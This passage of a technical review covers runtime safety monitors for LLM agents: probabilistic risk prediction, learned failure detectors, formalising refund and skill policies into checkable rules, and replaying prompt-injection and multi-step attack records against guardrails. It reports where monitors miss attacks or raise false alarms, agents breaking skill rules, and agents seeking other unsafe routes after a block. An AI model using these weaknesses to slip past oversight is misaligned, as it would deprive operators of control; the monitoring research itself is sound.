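A monitor can sometimes reach an early verdict without guessing. Ferrando describes monitors that use a model of the system to rule out some of the ways a run could continue. If every refund takes two hours to process and the deadline is one hour away, the monitor can already report that the deadline will be missed. Nobody has an exact model of a language model's behaviour, so researchers estimate that behaviour from recorded runs.

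### From recorded runs to a probability

Wang and Wei (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, treat the agent as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. The next state depends only on the current one. They first called their system Pro2Guard, and the 2026 version of the paper changes the name and the presentation of several results. The method has five steps:

1. **Collect runs.** The agent performs the task repeatedly before deployment, 30 times per task in the experiments.
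2. **Reduce each state to yes-or-no facts.** Take the rule that a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes have passed. With *n* facts there are at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and an expert removes the impossible ones.
3. **Estimate the transition probabilities.** The software counts how often each state follows another. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%.
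4. **Compute the risk.** For each state, a model checker computes the chance that a run continuing from there ever reaches an unsafe state.
5. **Intervene.** If the risk in the current state is too high, the monitor stops the agent, alerts a person or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

The 2025 version used the example of an agent that might switch on a microwave with a fork inside. The risk was 0.04 at the start and rose to 0.34 once the fork was inside. The transition probabilities below are invented, but they produce the same risks.

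| Current state | Nothing changes | Fork goes in | Microwave goes on | Task ends safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.06 | – | 0.44 |
| Fork inside | 0.50 | – | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Let *r* be the risk once the fork is inside. At the next step, the microwave turns on with probability 0.17, and the agent stays in the same state with probability 0.50, so *r* = 0.17 + 0.50*r*, which gives *r* = 0.34. If *q* is the risk at the start, then similarly *q* = 0.06 × 0.34 + 0.50*q*, so *q* is about 0.04.

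In the current version, the operator then chooses a threshold θ, the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe. The 2025 version instead set an upper limit on the risk, so a low threshold there corresponds to a high θ. With θ = 0.9, the monitor does nothing at the start, when the probability of staying safe is 0.96, but intervenes once the fork is in the microwave and the probability falls to 0.66. With θ = 0.5, it would not intervene before the microwave was on.

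An ordinary rule could also prevent this accident by holding the call that switches on the microwave, as AgentSpec does with risky actions. Prediction is more useful in the stove example, where the danger comes from leaving the stove unattended rather than from any single call.

### Rare events and the statistical bound

A transition that never occurred in 30 runs may still be possible. Wang and Wei therefore add one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. If the software saw *n<sub>ij</sub>* moves from state *i* to state *j*, out of *n<sub>i</sub>* moves from *i*, and *k<sub>i</sub>* transitions from *i* are possible, the estimate is

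(*n<sub>ij</sub>* + 1) / (*n<sub>i</sub>* + *k<sub>i</sub>*).

For example, if the agent left a state 18 times and always took the same one of two possible transitions, the other gets a probability of 1/20, or 5%. Impossible transitions keep a probability of zero. The adjustment prevents the monitor from assigning zero probability to a possible accident just because it hasn't been observed, but with so little data the 5% comes entirely from the formula.

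The statistical bound describes how many runs are enough. If *p* is the true probability of staying safe and *p̂* the estimate, the bound requires

Pr(|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true risk for at least 95% of the samples of runs the operator might have collected. A margin of 0.1 is still rather coarse for small risks, since the true risk could be as high as 0.14 when the estimate is 0.04.

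To meet this bound, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. A car is harder to model because it stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and small errors in the rare transitions greatly distort the estimate of long-run risk. For driving, Wang and Wei therefore leave out the imaginary observations and accept a weaker guarantee, which requires 185 to 1,016 runs. As a result, the driving model treats any transition missing from the recordings as impossible. Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario, too few to meet the bound in either domain, and they present the experiments as a test of whether the warnings are useful with little data.

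Even with enough runs, the bound does not account for a poor choice of which facts the model records. Suppose the retailer's model records whether the agent has promised a refund but not whether the return period has expired. Cases before and after the deadline would then share a state despite having very different risks, and more data would only make the estimate of their average risk more precise.

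### What early stopping costs

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The monitor either stopped the agent or added the rule and the evidence of risk to the agent's prompt to make it reflect.

| Response | θ | Unsafe tasks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
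| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Reflect | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The best-known figures from this experiment are relative to the agent's results without a monitor. At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented 93.6% of the unsafe outcomes, but the number of completed tasks fell to about 17.5% of the original. With reflection, 65.37% of the unsafe outcomes were prevented and the number of completed tasks fell to 80.4%. In absolute terms, the agent completed about one task in ten with stopping and just under half with reflection.

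Without a monitor, every task apparently ended as either unsafe or completed, so stopping tasks at random would lose about 1.5 completed tasks for each unsafe one it prevented (59.38 to 40.63). The monitor lost between 0.9 and 1.3, depending on the threshold, which is only slightly better than chance. With reflection, it lost only about 0.4. Some of that advantage may have come from the reminder itself, since the experiment didn't test giving the agent the same reminder without a prediction.

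The driving tests used Apollo, an autonomous driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. These results show that the method works on other kinds of system, but they provide little evidence about how predictable a language model is.

However, that lead came at θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have done as well. The rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and fell to zero only at θ = 0.3. At that setting, the seven warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and three came less than a second before. One of those three warned of a collision 0.34 seconds ahead, and the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute its output.

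### Learning warnings from past outcomes

Choosing the right facts takes expertise, so more recent systems learn the warning signs from recorded runs. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) uses about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks, labelled only with whether the agent eventually succeeded. A small neural network reads each step and updates the estimated chance of failure. Developers choose how far ahead it predicts, for instance three steps or to the end of the run. They set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs.

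The table compares the two settings. "Lead" is the share of a failed run that remained when the monitor raised an alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Caught, 3 steps ahead | Lead | False alarms | Caught, any distance ahead | Lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 17% | 12.3% | 87.8% | 55% | 10.8% |
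| WebArena (websites) | 51.4% | 4% | 7.4% | 65.7% | 40% | 9.1% |
| SkillsBench (tasks with written skills) | 74.1% | 6% | 9.0% | 69.6% | 56% | 10.1% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96.4% | 22% | 9.5% | 87.9% | 62% | 10.9% |

On τ²-Bench, a lead of 17% is two or three steps in a run of average length. In one case, an agent was helping a customer whose phone couldn't send picture messages. The alarm came at step 13 of 20, while the agent was repeating repairs without changing the network setting that caused the fault.

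The customer-service results look good partly because a third of the runs failed. If only 50 of the retailer's 1,000 cases failed, the three-step monitor would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 117 false alarms, so 30% of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm prompts the agent to reconsider, but not if it ends the conversation.

A monitor trained on task outcomes learns to predict failed tasks rather than rule violations. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules, such as refunding only to the original payment method or a gift card, and found violations in 21 runs. A run can still count as a success if the agent sends a refund to the wrong card.

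Rules can improve the predictions, though. One test added a rule that the agent must read data between any two changes it makes. Among runs that the learned model had placed in the same state, the risk of failure within three steps was 9.8% if the agent had kept to the rule and was ready for its next change, but 30.8% if it had broken the rule.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, ask the narrower question of whether the decisive error has just happened. They define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction could still have led to success. Their data consisted of about 2,300 runs by groups of agents on coding, mathematics and research tasks. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to read the run after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm. The trained model raised false alarms in 2.4% of safe runs and identified the exact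 step of the error in 59.5% of unsafe ones. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, were 43.2% and 54.0%.

AgentForesight detects an error rather than predicting it. It raises an alarm once the error is in the trace, ideally before other agents build on it. That leaves time to correct a wrong figure in a draft, but a refund to the wrong account would already have been sent.

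### When future runs differ from past ones

All these monitors rely on future runs resembling the recorded ones. That assumption hasn't been seriously tested for either the Markov chain or PrefixGuard. Every task in PrefixGuard's test data also appeared in its training data, and Huang and colleagues note that its performance on new tasks and agents is unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested their auditor on runs from other agent frameworks, where it identified the right step in 57.7% of cases. But that benchmark contains only failed runs, so it can't show whether false alarms would stay rare.

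*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a change of model directly. Its monitor learns what healthy runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kinds of task and the same tools. It scored 0.527, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's runs, it scored 0.885. Llama's failures were therefore detectable, but the monitor had first learned what was normal for Qwen. Both are small open models from 2024, and a switch between two versions of one commercial model might lower the score less.

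The evidence on other changes is less direct. Dubey concludes that the tools and the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, must also match. At a higher temperature, even a monitor calibrated on runs at that temperature raised false alarms in 36% of healthy runs. On runs that Zhang and colleagues collected with other agents and tasks, the monitor still ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, scoring 0.745. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures. There was also little time to act, since 61% of those runs ended within three steps of the error.

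None of these studies isolates the effect of a change in users. The retailer would face such a change every January, when many customers return presents and several refunds to one person become normal. A monitor trained on cases from the autumn might treat those refunds as a sign of trouble. Fraudsters also deliberately change their methods, and the monitor's own interventions alter the runs, as Ray's two imaginary agents illustrate.

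Fixed checks depend much less on past behaviour. Dubey wrote programs that recompute a total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every required call. Without any adjustment for Llama, these programs caught all 110 failed runs and flagged none of the ten correct ones. They find an error only after the agent has made it, but often early enough to repair it. In a separate test on 55 failed runs, Dubey returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and told it which check had failed. The agent then succeeded in 45% of cases, compared with 16% when it simply tried again.

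Ferrando suggests that a monitor should fall back on ordinary checking when its predictions are unreliable, so the retailer has to notice when that happens. A sudden rise in alarms on cases that end well is easy to see, but missed failures are harder to notice because they raise no alarm. It is safer to collect new runs and recalibrate the monitor after every change of model or tools, and to keep the fixed gate on the refund tool active whatever the monitor predicts.

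## Who writes the specifications, and do they say what was meant?

A gate on the refund tool enforces the rule somebody wrote, which may not be the rule the company wanted. Anyone who turns a policy into a formula has to settle questions the policy leaves open, and a monitor can't check whether they settled them correctly.

### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose the retailer's handbook contains the sentence "Large refunds need approval." An employee knows roughly what to do with it, but a program needs at least four decisions:

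| Decision | Possible answer | A case that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as large? | More than 100 euros per order, including earlier refunds | Two broken kettles on one order, refunded separately at 80 euros each |
| Whose approval? | A manager's, recorded by the approval system | The customer-service agent writes "approved" in its handover note |
| Approval of what? | One amount on one order | A manager approves a toaster refund, and the agent refunds a coffee machine |
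| For how long? | 24 hours, unless the manager withdraws it | A manager approves on Monday, and the agent pays on Thursday |

With these answers, the rule becomes

□ ∀*o*, *a* (*refund*(*o*, *a*) ∧ *refunded*(*o*) + *a* > 100 → (¬*withdrawn*(*o*) S<sub>≤24h</sub> *approved*(*o*, *a*)))

Here *refunded*(*o*) is the amount already refunded on order *o*, and *approved*(*o*, *a*) means that a manager approved a refund of *a* euros on that order. The approval must be at most 24 hours old and must not have been withdrawn.

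Even with this version, if a manager approves a refund of 120 euros, the agent can pay it twice within the day, because the same approval satisfies the formula both times. The retailer could instead have managers approve the new refund total for the order, so that the second payment would need an approval for 240 euros.

Someone with authority over refunds should make these decisions. Otherwise, a developer might set company policy by picking 100 euros because it is a round number.

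### Most safety benchmarks lack checkable rules

Researchers' own test sets rarely contain rules this precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents that use tools. They searched a large preprint server for papers from January 2022 to March 2026, with search terms derived from 15 papers they already knew. The search returned 553 papers, and 413 remained after they excluded robotics and reinforcement learning, where "agent" and "policy" mean something else. They then used GPT-5-nano, whose labels closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 100 papers, to filter out 112 that didn't propose a benchmark. They inspected the remaining 301 themselves and kept 80.

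They then coded each benchmark by the type of agent and by how precisely it specified the rules the agent had to follow.

| Rules in the benchmark | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 (61%) | The agent should refuse to forge a passport, but has no instruction to refuse |
| Broad goals only | 19 (24%) | "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with "unsafe" undefined |
| Checkable rules for the agent | 5 (6%) | An airline agent can't cancel a trip once the customer has flown part of it |
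| Checkable rules for one task | 2 (3%) | The agent asks permission before clicking a particular button |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) | – |

The first two rows make up the 85% of benchmarks without verifiable requirements. When no rule is written down, designers can disagree without noticing. One benchmark requires the agent to ask permission every time it shares private information, while another expects it to share confidential information in suitable contexts. CRMArena-Pro, which simulates sales and customer management, contradicts itself. In one task, the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified, on privacy grounds, and in another it should answer almost the same question.

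A benchmark can reasonably omit a rule, for example to test whether a model refuses to forge passports without being told to, but this leaves operators without a rule to check at run time. The review describes what researchers chose to measure, and companies may have much better rules in their own handbooks. Its most useful finding for the retailer is that only five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a limited job had checkable rules for the agent as a whole, although such rules are easiest to write for these agents.

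### Translating standards layer by layer

Some rules come from outside the company. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for translating standards into controls on agents. The standards include ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. They cover responsibilities and processes, and don't specify which tool calls to block. The method has five steps:

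1. **Extract the objective**, such as "ensure access is authorized and auditable".
2. **Rewrite it as a tuple** κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩. The parts are the person or agent acting, the action, the protected resource, the precondition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the accountable owner.
3. **Judge whether software can enforce it at run time.** A good candidate has a clear rule, depends on facts that are available before the action, and prevents harm that would be hard to undo.
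4. **Assign it to one or more layers**: governance objectives, system design, runtime checks, or assurance through logs and audits.
5. **Name the evidence and the owner**, so that an auditor can find out what happened and who is responsible.

For the refund rule, the tuple might contain the billing agent, a refund, the retailer's money, a total above 100 euros, escalation to a manager, the approval record and the head of finance. The formula above leaves out the last two.

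In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" is a good runtime rule, but a requirement that supplier rankings remain fair and open to challenge needs careful design, audits and human review. Koch points out that the organisation chose the EUR 5,000 threshold itself and that it doesn't follow from the ISO or NIST documents. The retailer therefore has to decide for itself what "large" means.

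Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards and hasn't tested the method on a deployed agent. The method is best treated as a checklist for a design review. One of its questions is whether a translation has narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading rule. The retailer would make this mistake if it turned "treat customers fairly" into "apply the same refund limit to everyone" and treated that rule as the whole requirement.

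### Rules in the documents that come with skills

Many agents load skills, which are bundles of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of task. The instructions often contain rules, but usually no software enforces them. *VIGIL* turns them into checks in three stages:

1. **Record the events.** Software converts the agent's tool calls into events with an action, named arguments, an output and a success or failure status.
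2. **Draft the rules.** Claude Opus 4.6 translates the skill's instructions into a small policy language with forms such as "never", "only after" and "must follow". It may use only actions, arguments and values that occur in the run. Ordinary software rejects invalid drafts, and the system reports clauses that it can't connect to the run as unsupported.
3. **Check them.** The solver Z3 tests each rule against the trace and identifies the call that broke it.

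In one run, an agent processing video from a moving car estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to find other moving objects. The rules required it to validate the estimate before using it, but it validated only the final output, which passed. VIGIL identified the step that used the unvalidated estimate.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 compliant runs. Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole trace, caught 48 violations and wrongly flagged 5 compliant runs. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL was barely ahead of its closest competitor (the judge on one, AgentSpec on the other). The researchers excluded runs in which the skill's rule was ambiguous, so the test leaves out the sentences that are hardest to translate.

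One of the false alarms came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The drafted version left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. If a model also left out the word "large" from the retailer's rule, a customer with a broken kettle would have to wait for a manager.

The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 runs using published skills from NVIDIA, Databricks, Cloudflare and others, with harmless stand-ins for the external commands. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. In some cases the agent had ignored a clear rule, for example by overwriting a file it was never supposed to overwrite. In others the documents were at fault. A set of NVIDIA skills had no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to a GPU cluster, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. In a Cloudflare bundle, an example broke the bundle's own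 rule about handling secrets.

The Databricks case lies somewhere in between. One skill required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was outdated, but the skills for deploying software didn't repeat the rule. The agent's version check didn't confirm that the version was suitable, but the agent continued anyway. The researchers attribute the failure to the agent, though repeating the rule might have prevented it.

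A translator can't recover a rule that no document contains. In a similar case involving security-testing skills, the researchers had to take the missing rule from another tool's documentation. The retailer also shouldn't rely entirely on a skill's own documents, because an attacker may have written them. VIGIL's security model therefore assumes that the operator supplies the specification.

### How accurate are rules drafted by models?

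Models can produce rules faster than people can review them. Hong and colleagues' automated hazard analysis for a medical assistant generated 5,138 candidate requirements, which they sampled and merged into a manageable list. Even a short policy may not translate completely into executable rules. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) compiles a car assistant's written policy into typed rules, only some of which can be executed.

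Wang and colleagues had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, draft rules in AgentSpec, their language for specifying triggers, checks and enforcement. For household tasks, they first summarised the hazards in ten guidelines. They then gave o1 a description of the agent, three sample rules and a tenth of the dangerous tasks as examples. They report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for the resulting rules.

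Wang and colleagues report the 95.56% as precision, which normally means the share of blocked tasks that were dangerous. But they also describe it as the share of dangerous tasks that the rules blocked, which is normally called recall, and it does equal 215 of the 225 tasks they held back for testing. The rules missed 4% of the dangerous tasks if this second description is right, or 29% if the reported recall is.

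Some of the rules o1 wrote were too broad, and others were too narrow. Given a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely, it banned pouring altogether, so the agent couldn't water a plant. For the coding agent, it protected sensitive files that appeared in its examples but overlooked similar ones. The driving rules, which came from traffic laws, prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, but one rule stopped the car abruptly for any obstacle within five metres.

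Results were much worse for translation into a planning language. *Planetarium* (2024) tests whether models can turn an English description of a planning problem into PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, the starting situation and the goal. GPT-4o's output looked valid in 94.4% of cases but was correct in only 24.8%. Dantas and colleagues report that the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

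The two tests measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted blocked tasks, so a crude rule can score well. *Planetarium* requires the whole problem to be equivalent to a reference, so a single missing fact makes the translation wrong. A rule that blocked every refund would stop 100% of unapproved large refunds but wouldn't be equivalent to the retailer's policy. The models also had different help, since o1 received examples and GPT-4o scored 24.8% without any.

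Newer models do far better on *Planetarium*. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 60 of its problems, and on others that involve time or numerical quantities. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on translating only the goal, using 90 descriptions written by company employees. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given planning model. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that translates English into temporal logic, which is closer to what a monitor needs.

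| Test | Model or system | Passed automatic checks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planetarium* | GPT-4o | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| Rosa and colleagues, *Planetarium* problems | GPT-5.5 | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Rosa and colleagues, time and numbers | GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 6.7% (exact match) |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 23.3% (exact match) |
| Balyo and colleagues, goals only | Six models from 2025 | – | 92–96% |
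| *NeuroNL2LTL*, temporal logic | Purpose-built system | 86.2% | 27.8% |

Rosa and colleagues' results, from first attempts without examples, show that the 24.8% is out of date for simple planning problems. However, *Planetarium* covers only three artificial settings, such as stacking blocks, and its descriptions are more formal than a staff handbook.

The low scores for time and numbers matter to a retailer whose rule contains "24 hours" and "100 euros", but the true accuracy is higher than the scores, by an unknown amount. For those test problems, Rosa and colleagues could check only whether the output had the same structure as the reference, and a different structure can have the same meaning.

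The temporal-logic result is also hard to extrapolate. The general-purpose models in that comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from 2024 and scored at most 15.4%. Current models would probably do better, as they do on *Planetarium*.

Most of the models Balyo and colleagues tested erred more often by formalising a goal that couldn't be expressed than by rejecting one that could. The first error was much more common before the prompt included examples of reasons to decline. If the retailer asks a model to formalise "be reasonable with loyal customers", the best answer is to explain why it can't.

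### How a wrong rule gives false assurance

Suppose a draft of the refund rule omits the order number, so any approval from the past 24 hours permits any refund. The retailer's managers approve dozens of refunds a day, so the monitor almost never blocks anything, and its weekly report shows full compliance. The monitor applies the formula correctly, but its verdicts don't show whether refunds followed the retailer's policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based security system for tool calls, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Dantas and colleagues make the same point about model checking, where a wrong formula can let an unsafe plan pass.

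People tend to notice when a rule is too strict, because customers complain when they don't get their money, but a rule that is too lenient causes no complaints until someone discovers the loss. Testing the agent before release won't help if the tests use the same specification, since they will contain the same mistake.

### Example traces and review by the policy's owner

The manager who owns the refund policy may not be able to read temporal logic, but can judge cases, such as the four in the last column of the first table. The manager decides what should happen in each case before seeing the monitor's verdict. If the two disagree, either the formula is wrong or the manager hadn't considered the case. Cases near the limits are especially useful, such as a refund of exactly 100 euros or an approval that is 25 hours old.

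*ToolGuardian* recommends that someone other than the rule's author write the scenarios, and that developers also use coverage and mutation tests. A coverage test shows whether the examples exercise every rule. In a mutation test, the developer damages a rule, for instance by deleting the condition that the approval must be for the same order. If every example still gets the same verdict, the examples don't test that condition and the retailer needs to add more.

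The owner can also review the rule in English. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes such a process for rules about who may access which data. A model fills in a fixed form for each sentence of the policy, and a compiler that uses no model turns the forms into rules, each linked to its original sentence. A model then translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original, while other checks test for signs of misreading. A person reviews the flagged rules before the policy takes effect. For the calendar rule, the reviewer would see "changes" beside "bulk changes".

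This works only if the process flags the right rules. Rosa and colleagues compared a model's judgements of whether 24 translations were faithful with their own, and the two agreed on 13. The model accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one may be more reliable. Still, a retailer with a few dozen rules should have the owner read all of them. This is easier if the model explains which phrase each part of the formula came from, as the prompt in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) requires.

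### Contradictions and rules that never fire

A solver can look for contradictions by searching for a trace that satisfies all the rules. A set of prohibitions always passes this check, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them. Suppose one rule allows a manager to approve a large refund only after the warehouse has inspected the item, and another allows the inspection only after the manager's approval. No large refund can go through, but a trace without one breaks neither rule. The retailer should have the solver search for a trace that obeys every rule and also contains a large refund.

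The opposite fault is a rule that never fires. It may refer to `issue_refund` when the actual tool is `refund_order`, or it may combine conditions that can't all be true. Comparing the tool names in the rule with the list of tools finds the first problem. Ray's analysis of which policies can ever block an action covers the second for a restricted class of rules.

A formula can be well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial but still not mean what was intended. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* test, 86.2% of the formulas passed these three checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula, so at least 58% passed and were still wrong.

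Replaying a rule on past cases can find mistakes that these checks miss. Suppose a developer wants a limit of 100 euros and writes it as 10,000, assuming that the refund tool records cents. If the tool records euros, the formula is still consistent and can fire, but only for refunds above 10,000 euros. The retailer knows roughly how many orders had refunds above 100 euros last month. If the rule didn't apply to any of them in the replay, someone should find out why before the gate goes live.

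## How much do monitors catch, and what do they cost in finished work?

A monitor that blocked every refund would never miss a fraudulent one, so a detection rate means little unless we also know how much legitimate work the monitor stops. Four measures matter here:

- **Detection rate:** of the runs that contain an attack or a violation, the share in which the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Firing rate on harmless runs:** of the runs without an attack, the share in which at least one rule fires.
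- **False-block rate:** of the actions that broke no rule, the share that the guardrail stopped.
- **Safe completion rate:** of all tasks, the share that the agent completed correctly without breaking a rule.

A rule that fires on a harmless run may still be correct. For example, if the agent refunds the right customer but skips the lookup, it has broken a rule without doing any harm.

A gate can lower an agent's completion rate while raising its safe completion rate. Suppose the retailer's agent completes 80 of 100 cases but breaks a rule in 10 of them, so its safe completion rate is 70%. A gate then stops all ten violations, and in six of those cases the agent finds a permitted way to finish. The gate also wrongly and permanently blocks five of the 70 cases that the agent had completed safely. The agent now completes 70 + 6 − 5 = 71 cases, all of them safely, so completion falls from 80%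 to 71% while safe completion rises from 70% to 71%.

### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026) measured how often an unmodified copy of the monitor MonPoly detected attacks and how often it fired on harmless runs. The paper replayed recorded runs and did not run an agent. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Another 483 came from STAC, a collection of attacks that each build up through a series of innocent-looking tool calls.

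The researchers wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or a configuration

Software classified each tool call by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name. The study also replayed R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

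| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs of GPT-4o | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 270 | 16.3% |

The rules did poorly on R-Judge because the harm there is mostly in what a text says. On STAC, two other monitors flagged the same 347 chains as MonPoly. This is good evidence that the software evaluated the rules correctly, but it doesn't show that the rules are good.

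The sample had only 123 harmless runs, so the true rate at which the rules flag such runs could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. This rate also depends heavily on the type of work. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking tasks involve moving money. In travel, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

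The 70.1% may also overstate how well the rules detect attacks. A run counts as detected if any rule fires on any call, including a call made for the user's own task. The rules fired in about 20% of the runs in which the attack failed, so some of the alarms in successful attacks may have been unrelated to the attack. The same caveat applies to the 52.4% of successful attacks in which a rule fired before the final harmful call. The study recommends the general rules for choosing runs for human review, not for automatic blocking.

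### Why the rules reduced to checks on the type of action

In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. The rules therefore fire on every risky action, and a list of suspicious words would give the same verdicts.

STAC's users can send further messages, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 chains. Permission is more common in τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service conversations, because its policies require the agent to ask before it changes anything. The customer gave permission before the change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure detection. AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge lack timestamps, which rules out testing time limits on them.

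The retailer could easily create the same problem if its managers approve refunds by phone and nobody records the calls. A rule requiring approval would then fire on every large refund, including the approved ones.

Rules that use provenance had more information available, because AgentDojo's runs show where some values came from. The narrower banking rule, which fires only on transfers to new payees, reduced alarms on harmless runs by more than it reduced detection. Narrowing a rule against sending data out had the same effect in office tasks. The broader version flagged 42.5% of successful attacks and 15.2% of harmless runs. When the researchers limited the rule to emails whose recipient hadn't appeared in the directory data the agent had retrieved, it flagged 39.2% and 10.9%.

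The gain was smaller when both narrower rules ran alongside the other general rules. Across all four kinds of task, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection barely changed (69.9% to 69.4%). Provenance rules also depend on a trustworthy record, and the record can't be trusted if outsiders can influence what counts as a trusted source.

### Twelve fields for each event

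The study proposes that future recordings include twelve fields for each event. The retailer might fill them in like this for the kettle refund:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 3 March, 14:32 |
| Actor | Billing agent |
| Tool | `refund_order` |
| Action | Refund |
| Object | The kettle order |
| Recipient | The customer's card |
| Source | The order lookup that supplied the card |
| Approval ID | Empty, because 80 euros needs no approval |
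| Session ID | The number of this customer's session |
| State before | 0 euros refunded on the order |
| State after | 80 euros refunded on the order |
| Trust domain | The retailer's own order system |

Existing benchmarks record the tool and the action, and often the object or recipient. They lack the timestamp, approval ID, session ID, both states and the trust domain. The software that runs the agent has all of these when it makes the call, so recording them should take little extra work.

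The list doesn't cover everything the retailer needs. It has no field for the refund amount. An auditor can work out the amount from the two states, but a gate has to read it from the call's arguments before the refund happens. The list also has no fields for token counts or message text. An approval field stays empty if the agent never pauses for approval.

### What the "verifier tax" study found

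A replay can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with live agents on τ-bench. Dantas and colleagues call its result the most consequential finding on enforcement in their review. They report that the verifier stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty both correctly and safely, because they turned to other unsafe routes.

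The original results support a weaker conclusion. Sah and colleagues ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, three times each. They compared a plain agent with two versions that added a planner and a verifier that could reject an action before it ran. The same model played every role. In one version, the verifier also received explicit safety rules, and the table compares that version with the plain agent.

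| Model and tasks | Completed, plain | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, plain | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

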